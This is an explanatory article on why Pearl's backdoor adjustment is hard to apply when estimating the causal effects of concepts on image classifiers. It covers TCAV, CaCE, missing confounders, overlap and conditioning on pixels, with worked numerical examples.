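# Why backdoor adjustment is impractical for confounded concepts in images

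## Confounded concept explanations and the backdoor formula

Backdoor adjustment is a statistical method for estimating the effect of one thing on another when nobody can run an experiment. The analyst groups cases that are alike in the relevant background factors, compares cases within each group, and averages the comparisons. The method could be used to study image classifiers, which take in the pixels of a picture and return a score for each of a list of classes. For example, someone who wants to know whether cars in a photograph raise a classifier's score for "bicycle" has to account for cars and bicycles appearing in the same streets. Yet in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) decided against backdoor adjustment for natural images because, they argued, nobody can account for all the background factors and the pixels cannot substitute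 for them.

### What a concept explanation claims

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which pass the pixels through a series of layers. Each layer turns its input numbers into new ones, called activations, and the last layer gives the class scores. Early methods for explaining a score gave every pixel a weight. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that such weights show only which parts of one picture were important, while people tend to reason in larger units. A concept is one of these units, a property of an image that a person can name, such as the presence of a car, stripes, blond hair or night-time.

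A concept explanation is a statement such as "stripes matter to this network's zebra score", and it usually covers a whole class of images. It can mean that stripes and high zebra scores occur together (the weak reading) or that removing the stripes would lower the score (the strong reading). People who audit a classifier nearly always need the strong reading. For example, some skin-cancer detectors rely on pen marks or plasters on the skin instead of the lesion. A hospital checking whether its own detector does this learns little from finding that plasters and high scores occur together in its archive.

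### How TCAV computes its score

The best-known method of this kind is TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced. It works on a finished network, without retraining. For the concept "striped" and the class "zebra" the steps are these:

1. The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures. Thirty pictures of the concept were enough in one of the original tests.
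2. The network processes both sets, and the analyst records the activations at one chosen layer.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The vector at right angles to its dividing plane, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept vector v.
4. For each zebra picture x, the analyst computes how fast the zebra score h rises as the activations a(x) move a tiny step along v. This is the directional derivative, S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v.
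5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is above zero.

A score of 0.87 means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score in 87% of zebra pictures. It doesn't measure how much the zebra score rises, because only the sign of S(x) counts. Even two random sets of pictures yield a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5.

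TCAV did well in its first trials, linking red to fire engines and stripes to zebras. In a controlled test, Kim and colleagues printed captions on photographs of cabs and cucumbers and trained networks that could use the picture, the caption or both. The TCAV scores closely matched what each network depended on. People who saw pixel maps for the same kind of network picked the more important of the two concepts 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

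### How correlated concepts mislead it

Goyal and colleagues illustrated the trouble with cars and bicycles whose presence has a correlation of 0.8. Suppose that each appears in half of the images, and that a bicycle classifier outputs 0.9 when there is a bicycle and 0.1 when there is none, whatever the cars. The data then look like this:

| Image contains | Share of images | Classifier's output |
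|---|---|---|
| Car and bicycle | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Car only | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Bicycle only | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.45 | 0.1 |

TCAV can give "car" the highest possible score even though cars have no influence on this classifier. Suppose that in the chosen layer, direction b encodes bicycles, a perpendicular direction c encodes cars, and the bicycle score rises along b and stays flat along c. In a simple version of step 3, the concept vector for "car" runs from the average activation of random images to the average activation of car images. Half of the random images contain a car and half contain a bicycle, while all of the car images contain a car and 90% also contain a bicycle. The vector is therefore 0.5c + 0.4b. Moving along it raises the bicycle score for every image because of the 0.4b term, so the TCAV score is 1.0. A term of 0.01b would give the same result, because the TCAV score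 depends on whether the bicycle score rises, not on how much.

A linear classifier could in principle find c alone if the layer encoded cars without error. In practice, according to *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024), these classifiers typically separate the two sets with 80–95% accuracy, and a bicycle is a useful hint where the evidence for a car is noisy. Repeating the procedure with new random pictures doesn't remove the bicycle part, because the car pictures stay the same. Nicolson and colleagues call such a vector entangled, and note that a TCAV score for one concept then includes the effect of the other without the analyst's knowledge.

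The same happens with real data. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) computed concept vectors for the 40 labelled attributes of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Attributes that often occur together, such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones", had nearly parallel vectors. The vectors for "beard" and "necktie" were also similar, presumably only because both appear on men. An analyst can reduce this confounding by choosing example pictures carefully, such as cars on empty motorways to exclude bicycles, but this only works for confounders the analyst has thought of.

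The most direct evidence comes from *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026), which tested explanation methods on a skin-cancer network that had never seen a microscope artefact in training and so could not have learned to use one. Rane and colleagues pasted the artefact into the audit images so that its correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The importance that a linear probe (a classifier testing whether a layer encodes a concept) assigned to the artefact rose with the correlation, reaching up to 12% of the total over all concepts. Concept vectors gave it scores that stayed high but fluctuated. The network was the same throughout, so the rise in the probe's score came entirely from the audit data. Rane and colleagues trace the error to omitted-variable bias, in which a method that looks at one concept at a time attributes to it the effects of whatever is correlated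 with it. Their own method, which weighs all the annotated concepts and the diagnosis jointly, kept the artefact below 1% in the last two layers, but it cannot find concepts that nobody has annotated.

Confounding does not explain all of TCAV's false alarms. Goyal and colleagues tested TCAV on synthetic pictures of red and green bars, with a network that sorted the bars by orientation, and reported that colour scored zero when it was independent of orientation. *Best of both worlds* (2021) used the same kind of bars, also with independent colour, but found that TCAV's test counted colour as significant in two of three layers. Some of TCAV's errors must therefore come from the way it turns derivatives into a score. Step 4 perturbs the network, so Goyal and colleagues are not quite right to describe TCAV as purely correlational. The correlations enter earlier, when the analyst fits the vector.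 A simpler measure is better for studying confounding by itself.

### The causal graph, CaCE and ConExp

Goyal and colleagues start from a causal diagram, with arrows from the concepts to the image and from the image to the classifier's output. The arrows into the image stand for everything that turns a scene into pixels: objects, light, camera angle and signal processing. This idea goes back to an earlier argument that a person's intention to write a 7 moves the hand and so produces the picture of a 7. The last arrow is the classifier, which the analyst can run at will. A dashed line between the concepts shows that other concepts, absent from the diagram, may influence both.

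In the example, a busy street could be a confounder, a common cause of the concept under study (car) and the outcome (the classifier's output). Streets bring both cars and bicycles, and the bicycles raise the output. A confounder makes the concept and the outcome correlate even if the concept has no effect on the outcome.

Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023) prefer to draw the first arrows differently in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, where the pixels cause a human annotator to choose the label. The two views concern different variables, since the car in the scene comes before the pixels and the annotation "car" comes after them. Asking what would happen to the output if the car were gone is a question about the car in the scene, and the annotation is a record of that car that may contain mistakes.

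The diagram corresponds to two equations. One, h, generates the concepts from random influences. The other, g, generates the image I from the concepts and some further randomness:

(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ) = h(ε)

I = g(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, ε′)

The do-operator is notation for changing this system from outside. Under do(C₀ = 1) the analyst overrules whatever value h gave to C₀, puts 1 in its place, leaves the other concepts alone and lets g produce the image. Observing C₀ = 1 is a different matter, since that only selects the images in which the concept happened to be present, along with everything that tends to accompany it. The Causal Concept Effect, CaCE, of a concept C on a classifier f is the average change in output under the intervention:

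CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Without the do-operator the same expression becomes the conditional difference, which Goyal and colleagues call ConExp and use as a baseline:

ConExp(C, f) = E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0]

Nine in ten of the images with a car also have a bicycle, so their average output is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. For images without a car, it is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. ConExp for "car" is therefore 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. If we put a car into every image and leave the bicycles as they are, half of the images still have a bicycle, and the average output is 0.5. The average is also 0.5 if we remove every car, so CaCE for "car" is 0.

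A second classifier might ignore bicycles and output 0.82 for any image with a car and 0.18 for any image without one. Its ConExp for "car" would also be 0.64, but so would its CaCE. An auditor who knows only that the ConExp is 0.64 cannot tell whether a classifier ignores cars or depends only on them. On the coloured bars, Goyal and colleagues measured a ConExp of 0.21 and a TCAV score of 0.76 for a colour whose true effect was 0.00.

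CaCE depends on g, so a car pasted onto a photograph may have a different effect from a car that drove into the scene. CaCE also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, which fails for mutually exclusive concepts such as day and night.

### The backdoor criterion and the adjustment formula

With control over g, an analyst could compute CaCE directly. Usually there is only a pile of photographs. The question is then whether the effect is identifiable, meaning that the observed data and the stated causal assumptions together allow only one value for it. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, gave a test that anyone can apply to a diagram. A backdoor path is any chain of arrows between the concept and the outcome, followed in either direction, that begins with an arrow pointing into the concept. A set of variables S satisfies the backdoor criterion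 if

- no variable in S is a descendant of the concept, that is, something the concept causes directly or through other variables;
- S blocks every backdoor path from the concept to the outcome.

A collider on a path is a variable into which two of the path's arrows point. S blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path that is not a collider, or if the path has a collider and neither that collider nor any of its descendants is in S. Colliders are treated differently because holding one fixed creates a dependence between its causes. Pearl's *Causal inference in statistics* illustrates this with two independent coin tosses. Once somebody announces that at least one coin shows tails, the result of the first toss carries information about the second.

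If S passes both tests, it is a valid adjustment set, and the interventional average follows from ordinary data:

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] = Σₛ E[f(I) | C = 1, S = s] · P(S = s)

For images with the concept, the formula averages the output within each level s of the adjustment set, then weights each average by that level's share of all images. The same formula with C = 0 gives the other term of CaCE.

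In the example, the backdoor path runs car ← street → bicycle → image → output. The bicycle is on this path and is not a collider, and cars do not cause bicycles, so "bicycle" alone satisfies the criterion. The output is 0.9 for images with a bicycle and 0.1 for images without one, whether or not there is a car. Half of all images have a bicycle, so the adjusted average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 with or without a car, and the effect is correctly 0. ConExp was wrong only because it gave the bicycle images a weight of 0.9 on one side of the comparison and 0.1 on the other, where the formula uses 0.5 on both.

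The calculation did not include the street, even though it is the actual confounder. An adjustment set does not have to contain every common cause, which is the best argument for trying the method on images. But the result depends on the classifier responding to nothing associated with streets other than cars and bicycles. If it also responded to asphalt, there would be a second backdoor path, car ← street → image → output, and adjusting for bicycles would not block it. The analyst would then also need data on the street, but nothing in the table of cars and bicycles would show this.

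Even a valid adjustment set is useless if some of the comparisons have no data behind them. The condition that they do is called overlap, or positivity. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, write it as

0 < P(C = 1 | S = s) < 1

for every level s that occurs. The example passes, with a probability of 0.9 among the bicycle images and 0.1 among the rest. With a correlation of 1.0 it would fail: no image would show a car without a bicycle, and the average that the formula calls for would not exist.

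D'Amour and colleagues stress that a longer list of covariates makes it more plausible that the list covers all the confounding, as the backdoor criterion requires, but also makes overlap harder to satisfy, because the covariates come closer to predicting the treatment perfectly. Many estimators need a stricter version of overlap, in which the probability of treatment stays between some margin η and 1 − η. D'Amour and colleagues prove that under this version no rule can guess the treatment from the covariates with an accuracy above 1 − η. In the example η is 0.1, and guessing "car" whenever there is a bicycle is right exactly 90% of the time. Adding the street, the daylight and the shop fronts to the list can only improve the guess. The groups also shrink quickly as the list grows. Ten yes-or-no concepts make 1,024 groups, so a collection of 10,000 photographs averages fewer than ten per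 group.

### The claim of 2019

Goyal and colleagues argue that researchers lack a good understanding of the complete causal graph behind natural images, and so cannot "confidently" use standard methods such as backdoor adjustment to measure CaCE on real photographs. The first part of their claim is that researchers generally "cannot hope to account for all the confounding factors" that link a concept with an image. Under the backdoor criterion, this means nobody can be sure that a given list of variables blocks every backdoor path. Goyal and colleagues do not rule out that adjustment would work for particular datasets.

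The second part explains why an analyst cannot avoid listing the confounders by holding the pixels fixed instead. Anything in a scene that affects the classifier does so through the pixels, which are all recorded, but Goyal and colleagues argue that the pixels lie causally downstream of the concepts and that one therefore "cannot simply condition on them". The presence of a car changes the pixels, so they are descendants of the concept, and the first condition of the backdoor criterion excludes descendants from the adjustment set.

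The paper gave no proof or experiment for either objection. It approximated the do-operator by editing images or generating new ones, and compared the results with ConExp and TCAV but not with any adjusted estimate. TCAV dates from 2017 and CaCE from 2019. Concept vectors are still widely used, as Erogullari and colleagues note, while better image generators have replaced those of 2019. The two objections do not depend on any of these tools, since they concern which variables an analyst can record and the direction of the causal arrows.

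## What an unknown causal graph leaves undecided

Goyal and colleagues said they avoided backdoor adjustment because nobody knows the complete causal graph behind natural images. An analyst may be missing some of the concepts that belong in the graph, or may have all of them but not know which ones cause which others. For CaCE, missing concepts are a much bigger problem than not knowing the causal relationships among them.

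### A concept missing from the list

Suppose that the bicycle classifier responds to the road surface as well as to bicycles, and that its output is

f = 0.1 + 0.6 · bicycle + 0.2 · road

where each variable is 1 if the thing is visible and 0 if it is not. Cars do not appear in the formula, so CaCE for "car" is 0. As before, 90% of the images with a car also have a bicycle, compared with 10% of the images without one. The road is visible in 80% of images with a car and 30% of images without a car, and these percentages are the same whether or not there is a bicycle. Nobody has labelled the road. It is an unlabelled confounder, meaning a confounder that shows in the images but that no annotation records.

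An analyst who has labels for cars and bicycles sees these averages:

| Image contains | Share with a visible road | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Car and bicycle | 80% | 0.86 |
| Bicycle only | 30% | 0.76 |
| Car only | 80% | 0.26 |
| Neither | 30% | 0.16 |

The car images score 0.10 higher at both levels of "bicycle", so adjusting for bicycles gives an effect of 0.10. This is much better than the ConExp value of 0.58, but it is still wrong. The remaining error is the road's effect on the output multiplied by the difference in how often the road appears, 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.3). Leaving out a concept therefore causes no error if the classifier ignores it, or if it is equally common with and without cars.

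The analyst cannot detect this error from the table, because a classifier with the output 0.16 + 0.6 · bicycle + 0.1 · car would produce the same four averages, and for that classifier an effect of 0.10 would be correct. The only visible difference is that the first classifier's output varies within each group (0.9 or 0.7 for images with a car and a bicycle, depending on the road). But this only shows that something unlabelled affects the output. It could be dim light, which would cause no bias if it were equally common with and without cars. Goyal and colleagues' method also relies on hidden confounding being unimportant, and they acknowledge that no statistical test can check this.

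An analyst can still bound the error by making assumptions about the missing concept. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, suggest this method, called sensitivity analysis, for cases where no available adjustment set works. For example, if a missing concept changes the output by at most 0.2, and its frequency differs by at most 50 percentage points between images with and without cars, the bias is at most 0.10. But a street scene contains many unlabelled concepts, and their biases can add up.

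The other option is to lengthen the list of concepts, which *OCCAM* (2026) does by proposing concepts separately for each image instead of drawing them from a fixed vocabulary. This should catch many concepts that a fixed list leaves out, but the proposals for any one image are still finite, and adjustment would also require knowing which images lack each concept. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) warns that if only one of two correlated concepts is in the vocabulary, an image generator may learn a mixture of both under the listed concept's name. An effect reported for "car" could then be the combined effect of a car and the road it is on.

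### Total and direct effects

Unknown arrows cause trouble even if every concept has a label. Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, describe an imaginary collection of portraits in which 40% of the old people and 20% of the young people have grey hair. Suppose we use it to study a classifier that scores how likely someone is to be retired:

f = 0.2 + 0.3 · old + 0.5 · grey

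If ageing turns hair grey, making people old raises the score by 0.3 directly and by another 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.10 through their hair colour, for a total effect of 0.40. Adjusting for hair colour compares old and young people with the same hair, and gives only 0.30. Hair colour is a mediator here, meaning that it lies on a causal path from the concept to the outcome. The backdoor criterion excludes it because it is a descendant of age. Cinelli and colleagues call the error from adjusting for a mediator overcontrol bias.

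The 0.30 is the direct effect of age, which is how much the score changes with age if hair colour stays fixed. It would also be the total effect if age did not influence hair colour and some other factor caused both. Hair colour would then belong in the adjustment set, and the unadjusted 0.40 would be confounded. The data and the formula are the same in both cases, so the analyst needs to know whether age influences hair colour to tell which number is the total effect.

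Total and direct effects can have opposite signs. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, simulate parental income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S, with F = 2P³ and S = F − P² apart from noise. Raising income from 0 to 1.5 lowers the salary by 2.25 if funding stays fixed (the direct effect), but raises it by 4.5 if funding responds (the total effect).

The effect an auditor should measure depends on the purpose of the audit. If a recruitment classifier responds only to grey hair, the direct effect of age is zero, but old people still get different scores from young people because more of them have grey hair. A company worried about age discrimination would need the total effect, whereas a researcher asking which visible features the classifier uses would need the direct effect.

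### When the arrows do not matter

CaCE avoids this ambiguity by definition. Its intervention leaves all the other concepts alone, so there is no difference between total and direct effects. In Goyal and colleagues' model, only the random influence ε connects the concepts, and every backdoor path has the form

C₀ ← ε → Cⱼ → I → f(I)

and passes through some other concept Cⱼ. Adjusting for all the other concepts blocks every one of these paths.

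The equations of the model give the same result. Write c for the values of all the concepts except C₀. The remaining randomness in the image, ε′, is independent of ε, so knowing the concepts tells us nothing about it. Images that happen to have C₀ = 1 and the other values c therefore have the same average output as images in which somebody has set C₀ to 1 and the others happen to be c:

E[f(I) | C₀ = 1, c] = E[f(g(1, c, ε′))]

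Weighting these averages by how common c is among all images, as the adjustment formula does, gives the interventional average. The analyst does not need to know why the concepts are correlated. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the same argument for algorithms with several recorded inputs. If a hidden common cause makes the inputs correlate, adjusting for all the other inputs gives the effect of the one under study, even though the common cause is not observed. Loftus and colleagues add that standard plots that vary one input and keep the rest at their recorded values show direct effects, while total effects require a causal model of the inputs.

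Goyal and colleagues therefore ask for more than they need to estimate CaCE. With a complete list of concepts and data for every comparison, adjustment would recover CaCE even if none of the arrows between the concepts were known. The main obstacle is that the list is incomplete. If roads are missing from the list, they become part of ε′, which is then correlated with cars, and the equation above fails.

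Janzing and colleagues' setting is easier in two ways. A program's inputs are all known by construction, and an analyst can enter any combination of them. In one of their examples, the output is simply x₁, and x₂ equals x₁ in all the data. Running the program with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 shows that x₂ has no effect, even though the data contain no such case. A classifier takes pixels, so an analyst who wants to enter "car, no bicycle" must first find or make a suitable picture.

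When the list of labelled concepts is incomplete, the arrows in the causal graph matter again, because adjusting for every available label can add bias. Suppose half the photographs in a set were taken in a city centre and, independently, half were taken on a race day. A photograph shows a crowd if either is true. Cars appear in 80% of the city-centre photographs and 20% of the others. Banners appear in every race-day photograph, and the classifier's output is 0.1 + 0.4 · banner. Only cars and crowds have labels.

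Cars and banners are independent, so ConExp for "car" is correctly 0. But among the photographs with a crowd, banners appear in 56% of those with a car and 83% of those without. A crowd without a car probably did not gather in the city centre, so a race is more likely to explain it. Within this group, images with a car therefore score 0.11 lower than images without one. Photographs without a crowd never have banners and show no difference. Since three quarters of the photographs have a crowd, adjusting for crowds gives an effect of −0.08, even though there was no effect and no confounding.

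Cinelli and colleagues call this M-bias, after the shape of the diagram. "Crowd" is a collider between the city centre and the race. If the classifier also responded to crowds, the analyst's estimate would be biased either way, because leaving crowds out would leave one backdoor path open and adjusting for them would open another. Cinelli and colleagues point out that the analyst needs further assumptions to tell which choice gives the smaller bias.

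A hidden cause can also bias the estimate of a direct effect without biasing the estimate of the total effect. Suppose smoking causes both grey hair and wrinkles, nobody has labelled smoking or wrinkles, and the retirement classifier responds to wrinkles. If smoking is equally common among old and young people, it doesn't confound the total effect of age. But young people with grey hair are more likely to be smokers than old people with grey hair, so comparing people with the same hair colour mixes the effect of age with the effect of wrinkles caused by smoking.

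### Why data do not settle the arrows

In *CausalGAN*, a paper on generating portraits from a causal graph, Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues (2017) note that several graphs can produce the same joint distribution even with only two variables, such as the gender and moustache labels in CelebA. If gender causes moustaches, giving everyone a moustache produces women with moustaches. A graph with the arrow reversed can match the labels equally well, but in that graph giving everyone a moustache turns everyone into a man. We can choose between these two graphs by common sense, but not from the label frequencies alone. Kocaoglu and colleagues warn that a generator with wrong arrows can still get ordinary conditional distributions right while getting interventions wrong.

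Having the pictures as well as the labels doesn't solve the problem. Pan and Bareinboim show this with two models of the portraits described above. In both, 60% of the people are old, 40% of the old people have grey hair and 20% of the young people do. (The paper is inconsistent about its age variable Y, but its numbers require Y = 0 to mean old.) The models differ only in where the hair colour comes from:

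- In one model, age determines the chance of grey hair.
- In the other, a background factor determines age and also the chance of grey hair. Age itself has no influence on hair.

Without interventions, age always matches the background factor, so each person has the same age and hair in both models. Both models also turn these features into a picture in the same way. They therefore produce identical distributions of labels and images, and no amount of observational data could distinguish them.

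The two models differ in what would happen if somebody changed people's age. In the first model, 40% of people would have grey hair if everyone were old and 20% if everyone were young, so the effect of age on grey hair is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. In the second model, 32% would have grey hair in either case, so the effect is 0. The total effect of age on the retirement classifier is therefore 0.40 in the first model and 0.30 in the second. The direct effect is 0.30 in both, so CaCE with the other concepts held fixed avoids this particular problem.

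Pan and Bareinboim also study pairs of images, each consisting of an original and the picture that would have resulted if some concept had been different. They call the joint distribution of such pairs an image counterfactual distribution. They prove that it is "almost never uniquely computable" from observational data (Corollary 3.1) and that it remains unidentifiable even if the analyst knows both the causal diagram and the full distribution of labels and images (Theorem 3.4).

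These theorems concern a stronger target than an average effect, so they don't prove that CaCE is out of reach. A third model of the portraits shows the difference. It has the same diagram as the first, with age causing grey hair, and again produces the same labels and images. In the first model, whether a person would be grey when old is independent of whether they would be grey when young. In the third, everyone who would be grey when young would also be grey when old. The average effect of age on grey hair is 0.2 in both models, but the chance that a young man without grey hair would have it if he were old is 0.4 in the first and 0.25 in the third.

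The averages can still agree. In the first model, ageing gives grey hair to 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of people and takes it away from 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, a net gain of 20 percentage points. In the third model, it gives grey hair to 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% and takes it away from nobody. The net gain is all an auditor needs for CaCE, but editing one person's portrait requires knowing how ageing would affect that person's hair.

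Unlabelled features can also change individual image pairs without changing the average. Pan and Bareinboim compare a model in which smiling is a fair coin toss with one in which changing a person's age always reverses the smile. In both models, half of the old people and half of the young people smile, so the average is the same, but the edited portraits look different. The diagram in their theorem also allows unlabelled features to be confounded with age. This is more worrying for CaCE because such confounding would bias the average too, as the missing road did.

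Practical methods have not removed these limits. Pan and Bareinboim's generator aims only to keep chosen features within the range that the data and the diagram allow. *Causal-Adapter* (2025), another portrait editor, could often reverse its edits to recover the original picture, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee identifiability. The graph can be learned from concept labels under extra assumptions, but *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* cautions that a learned causal model can pick up the same spurious correlations as the classifier. The graph must also describe the right causal structure. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the causal structure of a model's reasoning from that of the world.

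### More combinations than images

Even if the analyst had a complete list, adjusting for everything on it would require images of nearly every combination. CelebA has 202,599 images with 40 yes-or-no attributes each, according to MMLab's official page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*. Those attributes define 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, which is more than five million for every image.

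Most of these combinations never occur. *From A Glance to "Gotcha"* (2020), a paper on searching for faces, counted 115,114 combinations in CelebA, which is fewer than two images per combination on average. The most common one occurred only 358 times. *Generative Models of Visually Grounded Imagination* (2017) counted only 96,486 combinations of the 40 attributes, and 3,690 when it used 18 of them. Using only 18 attributes makes the groups larger, but the other 22 become missing concepts.

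Groups with very few images can be worse than empty ones. *Generative Models of Visually Grounded Imagination* shows all nine CelebA images labelled both bald and not male, and all nine are mislabelled. An analyst estimating the effect of baldness while adjusting for gender would compute the average output for bald women from these nine images, and the formula would weight that average by the share of women in the whole collection.

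In the street example, adjusting for the road as well removes the bias but also weakens overlap. The lowest probability of a car falls from 0.1 to 0.03, in images with neither a bicycle nor a road. D'Amour and colleagues derive a general limit on how much images with and without a concept can differ if overlap holds with a given margin. Suppose half of the images have the concept, the margin is 0.1, and the other concepts are independent of one another within each group. With 39 other yes-or-no concepts, their frequencies can differ between the groups by at most 21 percentage points on average. With 1,000, the limit is 4 points. Strong correlations among the concepts loosen this limit, but the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) still calls overlap a strong requirement for observational studies with many covariates.

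Modelling assumptions can replace some of the missing images. The simplest assumption is that each concept adds a fixed amount to the output. A regression then has to estimate 41 numbers instead of 1.1 trillion averages. This assumption is true for the street classifier, and a regression on cars, bicycles and roads would correctly give cars an effect of 0. But suppose no photograph showed a bicycle on a road. The regression would predict 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.9 for such a picture, and if the classifier actually responded differently to the combination, no observation would reveal the error.

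D'Amour and colleagues describe several weaker assumptions. One is that only a few of the listed concepts help predict the concept under study, so overlap is necessary only for those few. Another is that the concepts are related through a hidden class. For example, if the other concepts carried no further information about cars once the type of scene was known, overlap within scene types would be enough. In both cases, the smaller set of concepts or the hidden class must also account for all the confounding. This is another assumption about the causal graph, and the analyst was trying to avoid making such assumptions.

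An analyst can instead simplify the outcome. Images with the same value of 0.6 · bicycle + 0.2 · road are comparable for the street classifier, whatever else they contain. D'Amour and colleagues call such a summary a prognostic score, and overlap in the score can be much easier to achieve than overlap in all the concepts. But the analyst has to know how the other concepts affect the classifier, which is much of what a concept explanation is supposed to find out.

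Finally, the analyst might assume that the concept has the same effect in every group, estimate that effect in the groups that have images both with and without the concept, and apply the result everywhere. Without this assumption, dropping the groups that lack overlap changes which effect is estimated, because the concept may have a different effect in the remaining images. It can also leave very little data. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if the other concepts predict the one under study with 99% accuracy, at most a tenth of the images can have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 of containing it.

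## Why conditioning on pixels does not remove confounding

Nobody had labelled the road that biased the estimate for cars, but it was visible in the photographs, as are most concepts that an analyst might leave off the list. Goyal and colleagues rejected, in one sentence, the idea of adjusting for the whole image instead of the list, because the concepts cause the pixels. The idea is appealing because the pixels record every visible confounder and the classifier responds to nothing else. The street example shows what happens if an analyst tries it.

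### Every effect becomes zero

If the adjustment set is the image, each of its levels is a single picture i, and the comparison within that level is

E[f(I) | C = 1, I = i] − E[f(I) | C = 0, I = i] = f(i) − f(i) = 0

because the output depends only on the pixels. Averaging these zeros over all pictures gives zero again. Nothing in the derivation depends on which concept C is or on how the classifier works, so the estimated effect is zero for every concept and every classifier.

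An estimated effect of zero is correct for cars but wrong for bicycles, whose true effect is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Adjusting for the image replaces both terms with 0.5, the average output over the whole collection. By this method, a skin-cancer detector that relied entirely on plasters would appear unaffected by them.

The backdoor criterion rules out adjusting for the image because the image is a descendant of the concept. The concept also affects the output only through the image. In the retirement example, adjusting for grey hair removed only the part of age's effect that passed through hair. The whole effect of a bicycle passes through the image, so adjusting for the image removes all of it.

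The zero would be right under the alternative diagram, in which the pixels cause the annotation. The pixels are then a common cause of the annotation and the classifier's output, so they are a valid adjustment set. The effect of the annotation is also zero, since editing the label file does not change the output of a classifier that reads only pixels. But an auditor wants to know how the bicycle in the scene affects the output, which is a different effect from that of the annotation.

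Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) argue in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* that pixels constitute the features of an image, much as atoms constitute a table, and do not cause them. Conditioning on pixels also fails on this view, because such a feature cannot change unless at least one pixel does.

### No picture both with and without a bicycle

The calculation above used a value for a case that never occurs. If picture i shows a bicycle, there are no data on picture i without a bicycle. Pan and Bareinboim explicitly assume in their model that the image determines every labelled concept, so P(C = 1 | I = i) is always 0 or 1, which violates overlap.

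Researchers who study the effects of text have the same problem. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, ask whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. The topic of the email may affect both its tone and the speed of the reply. Adjusting for the entire text would account for the topic, but the text also determines whether the email is polite, so no polite email can be compared with a rude one that has the same text. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for any numerical summary that captures the whole text, and notes that the effect is then not identified.

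For a classifier, we can fill the gap with f(i), because we know what the program would output for those pixels whatever the label says. Regression software has no such rule. Suppose a regression contains the bicycle label B and also a flexible function of the pixels. The flexible part can learn to detect bicycles by itself, which gives it a variable b(I) that always equals B. The equation

f = 0.1 + w · B + (0.8 − w) · b(I)

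then fits the data perfectly for any value of w. The software might report an effect of 0.8, 0 or −5, depending on its settings. Gui and Veitch warn that a model in this position may ignore the label and use only the text, which corresponds to w = 0.

Collecting more photographs would not help. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) distinguishes a treatment that is nearly certain given the true confounders from one that only looks nearly certain because the analyst has controlled for too much else. The effect is identifiable only in the second case. All four combinations of cars and bicycles occur in the street data, so overlap holds for the concepts and fails only for the pixels. This is a reason to compress the image into fewer features, but learned features can still reveal the concept under study. *Estimating Visual Attribute Effects in Advertising from Observational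 Data* (2026) calls this problem visual treatment leakage.

Ambiguous pictures don't solve the problem. If half of the annotators label a distant blur as a bicycle, the same picture appears both with and without the bicycle label, so overlap holds. But the classifier gives the picture the same output either way, so the contrast is again f(i) − f(i) = 0.

### Outcomes that depend on more than the image

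A different error can appear when the outcome is a human response. People may react to a photograph's caption, its price or the person who posted it, as well as to its pixels. If one of these factors also influenced how the photograph looks, the image is a collider between that factor and the concept under study.

The two independent coins in the earlier example become dependent if we keep only the tosses with at least one head. Among those tosses, the first coin always shows heads when the second shows tails, but only half the time when the second shows heads.

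Now the first coin decides whether the sun shines on a seller's product, and the second decides whether the seller owns studio lamps. The photograph is bright if either is true and dark otherwise. Sellers with lamps also have better reviews, so 40% of their visitors buy, compared with 20% for other sellers. Brightness does not influence buyers, so the true effect of sunshine is zero. An unadjusted comparison of sales with and without sunshine gives the correct answer, since 30% of visitors buy in both cases.

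Holding the image fixed introduces an error. Among bright photographs, all of those without sunshine come from sellers with lamps, and 40% of their visitors buy. Only half of the bright photographs with sunshine come from sellers with lamps, and 30% of their visitors buy. Sunshine therefore appears to cut sales by 10 percentage points. Dark photographs can't be compared this way because none of them has sunshine.

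In this example, the comparison is biased because a bright picture does not reveal the weather. A real photograph often would, for instance through sharp shadows, but then overlap would fail and the analyst would have no comparison to make. This particular bias does not arise for classifiers, because the seller's reviews cannot change the output once the pixels are fixed.

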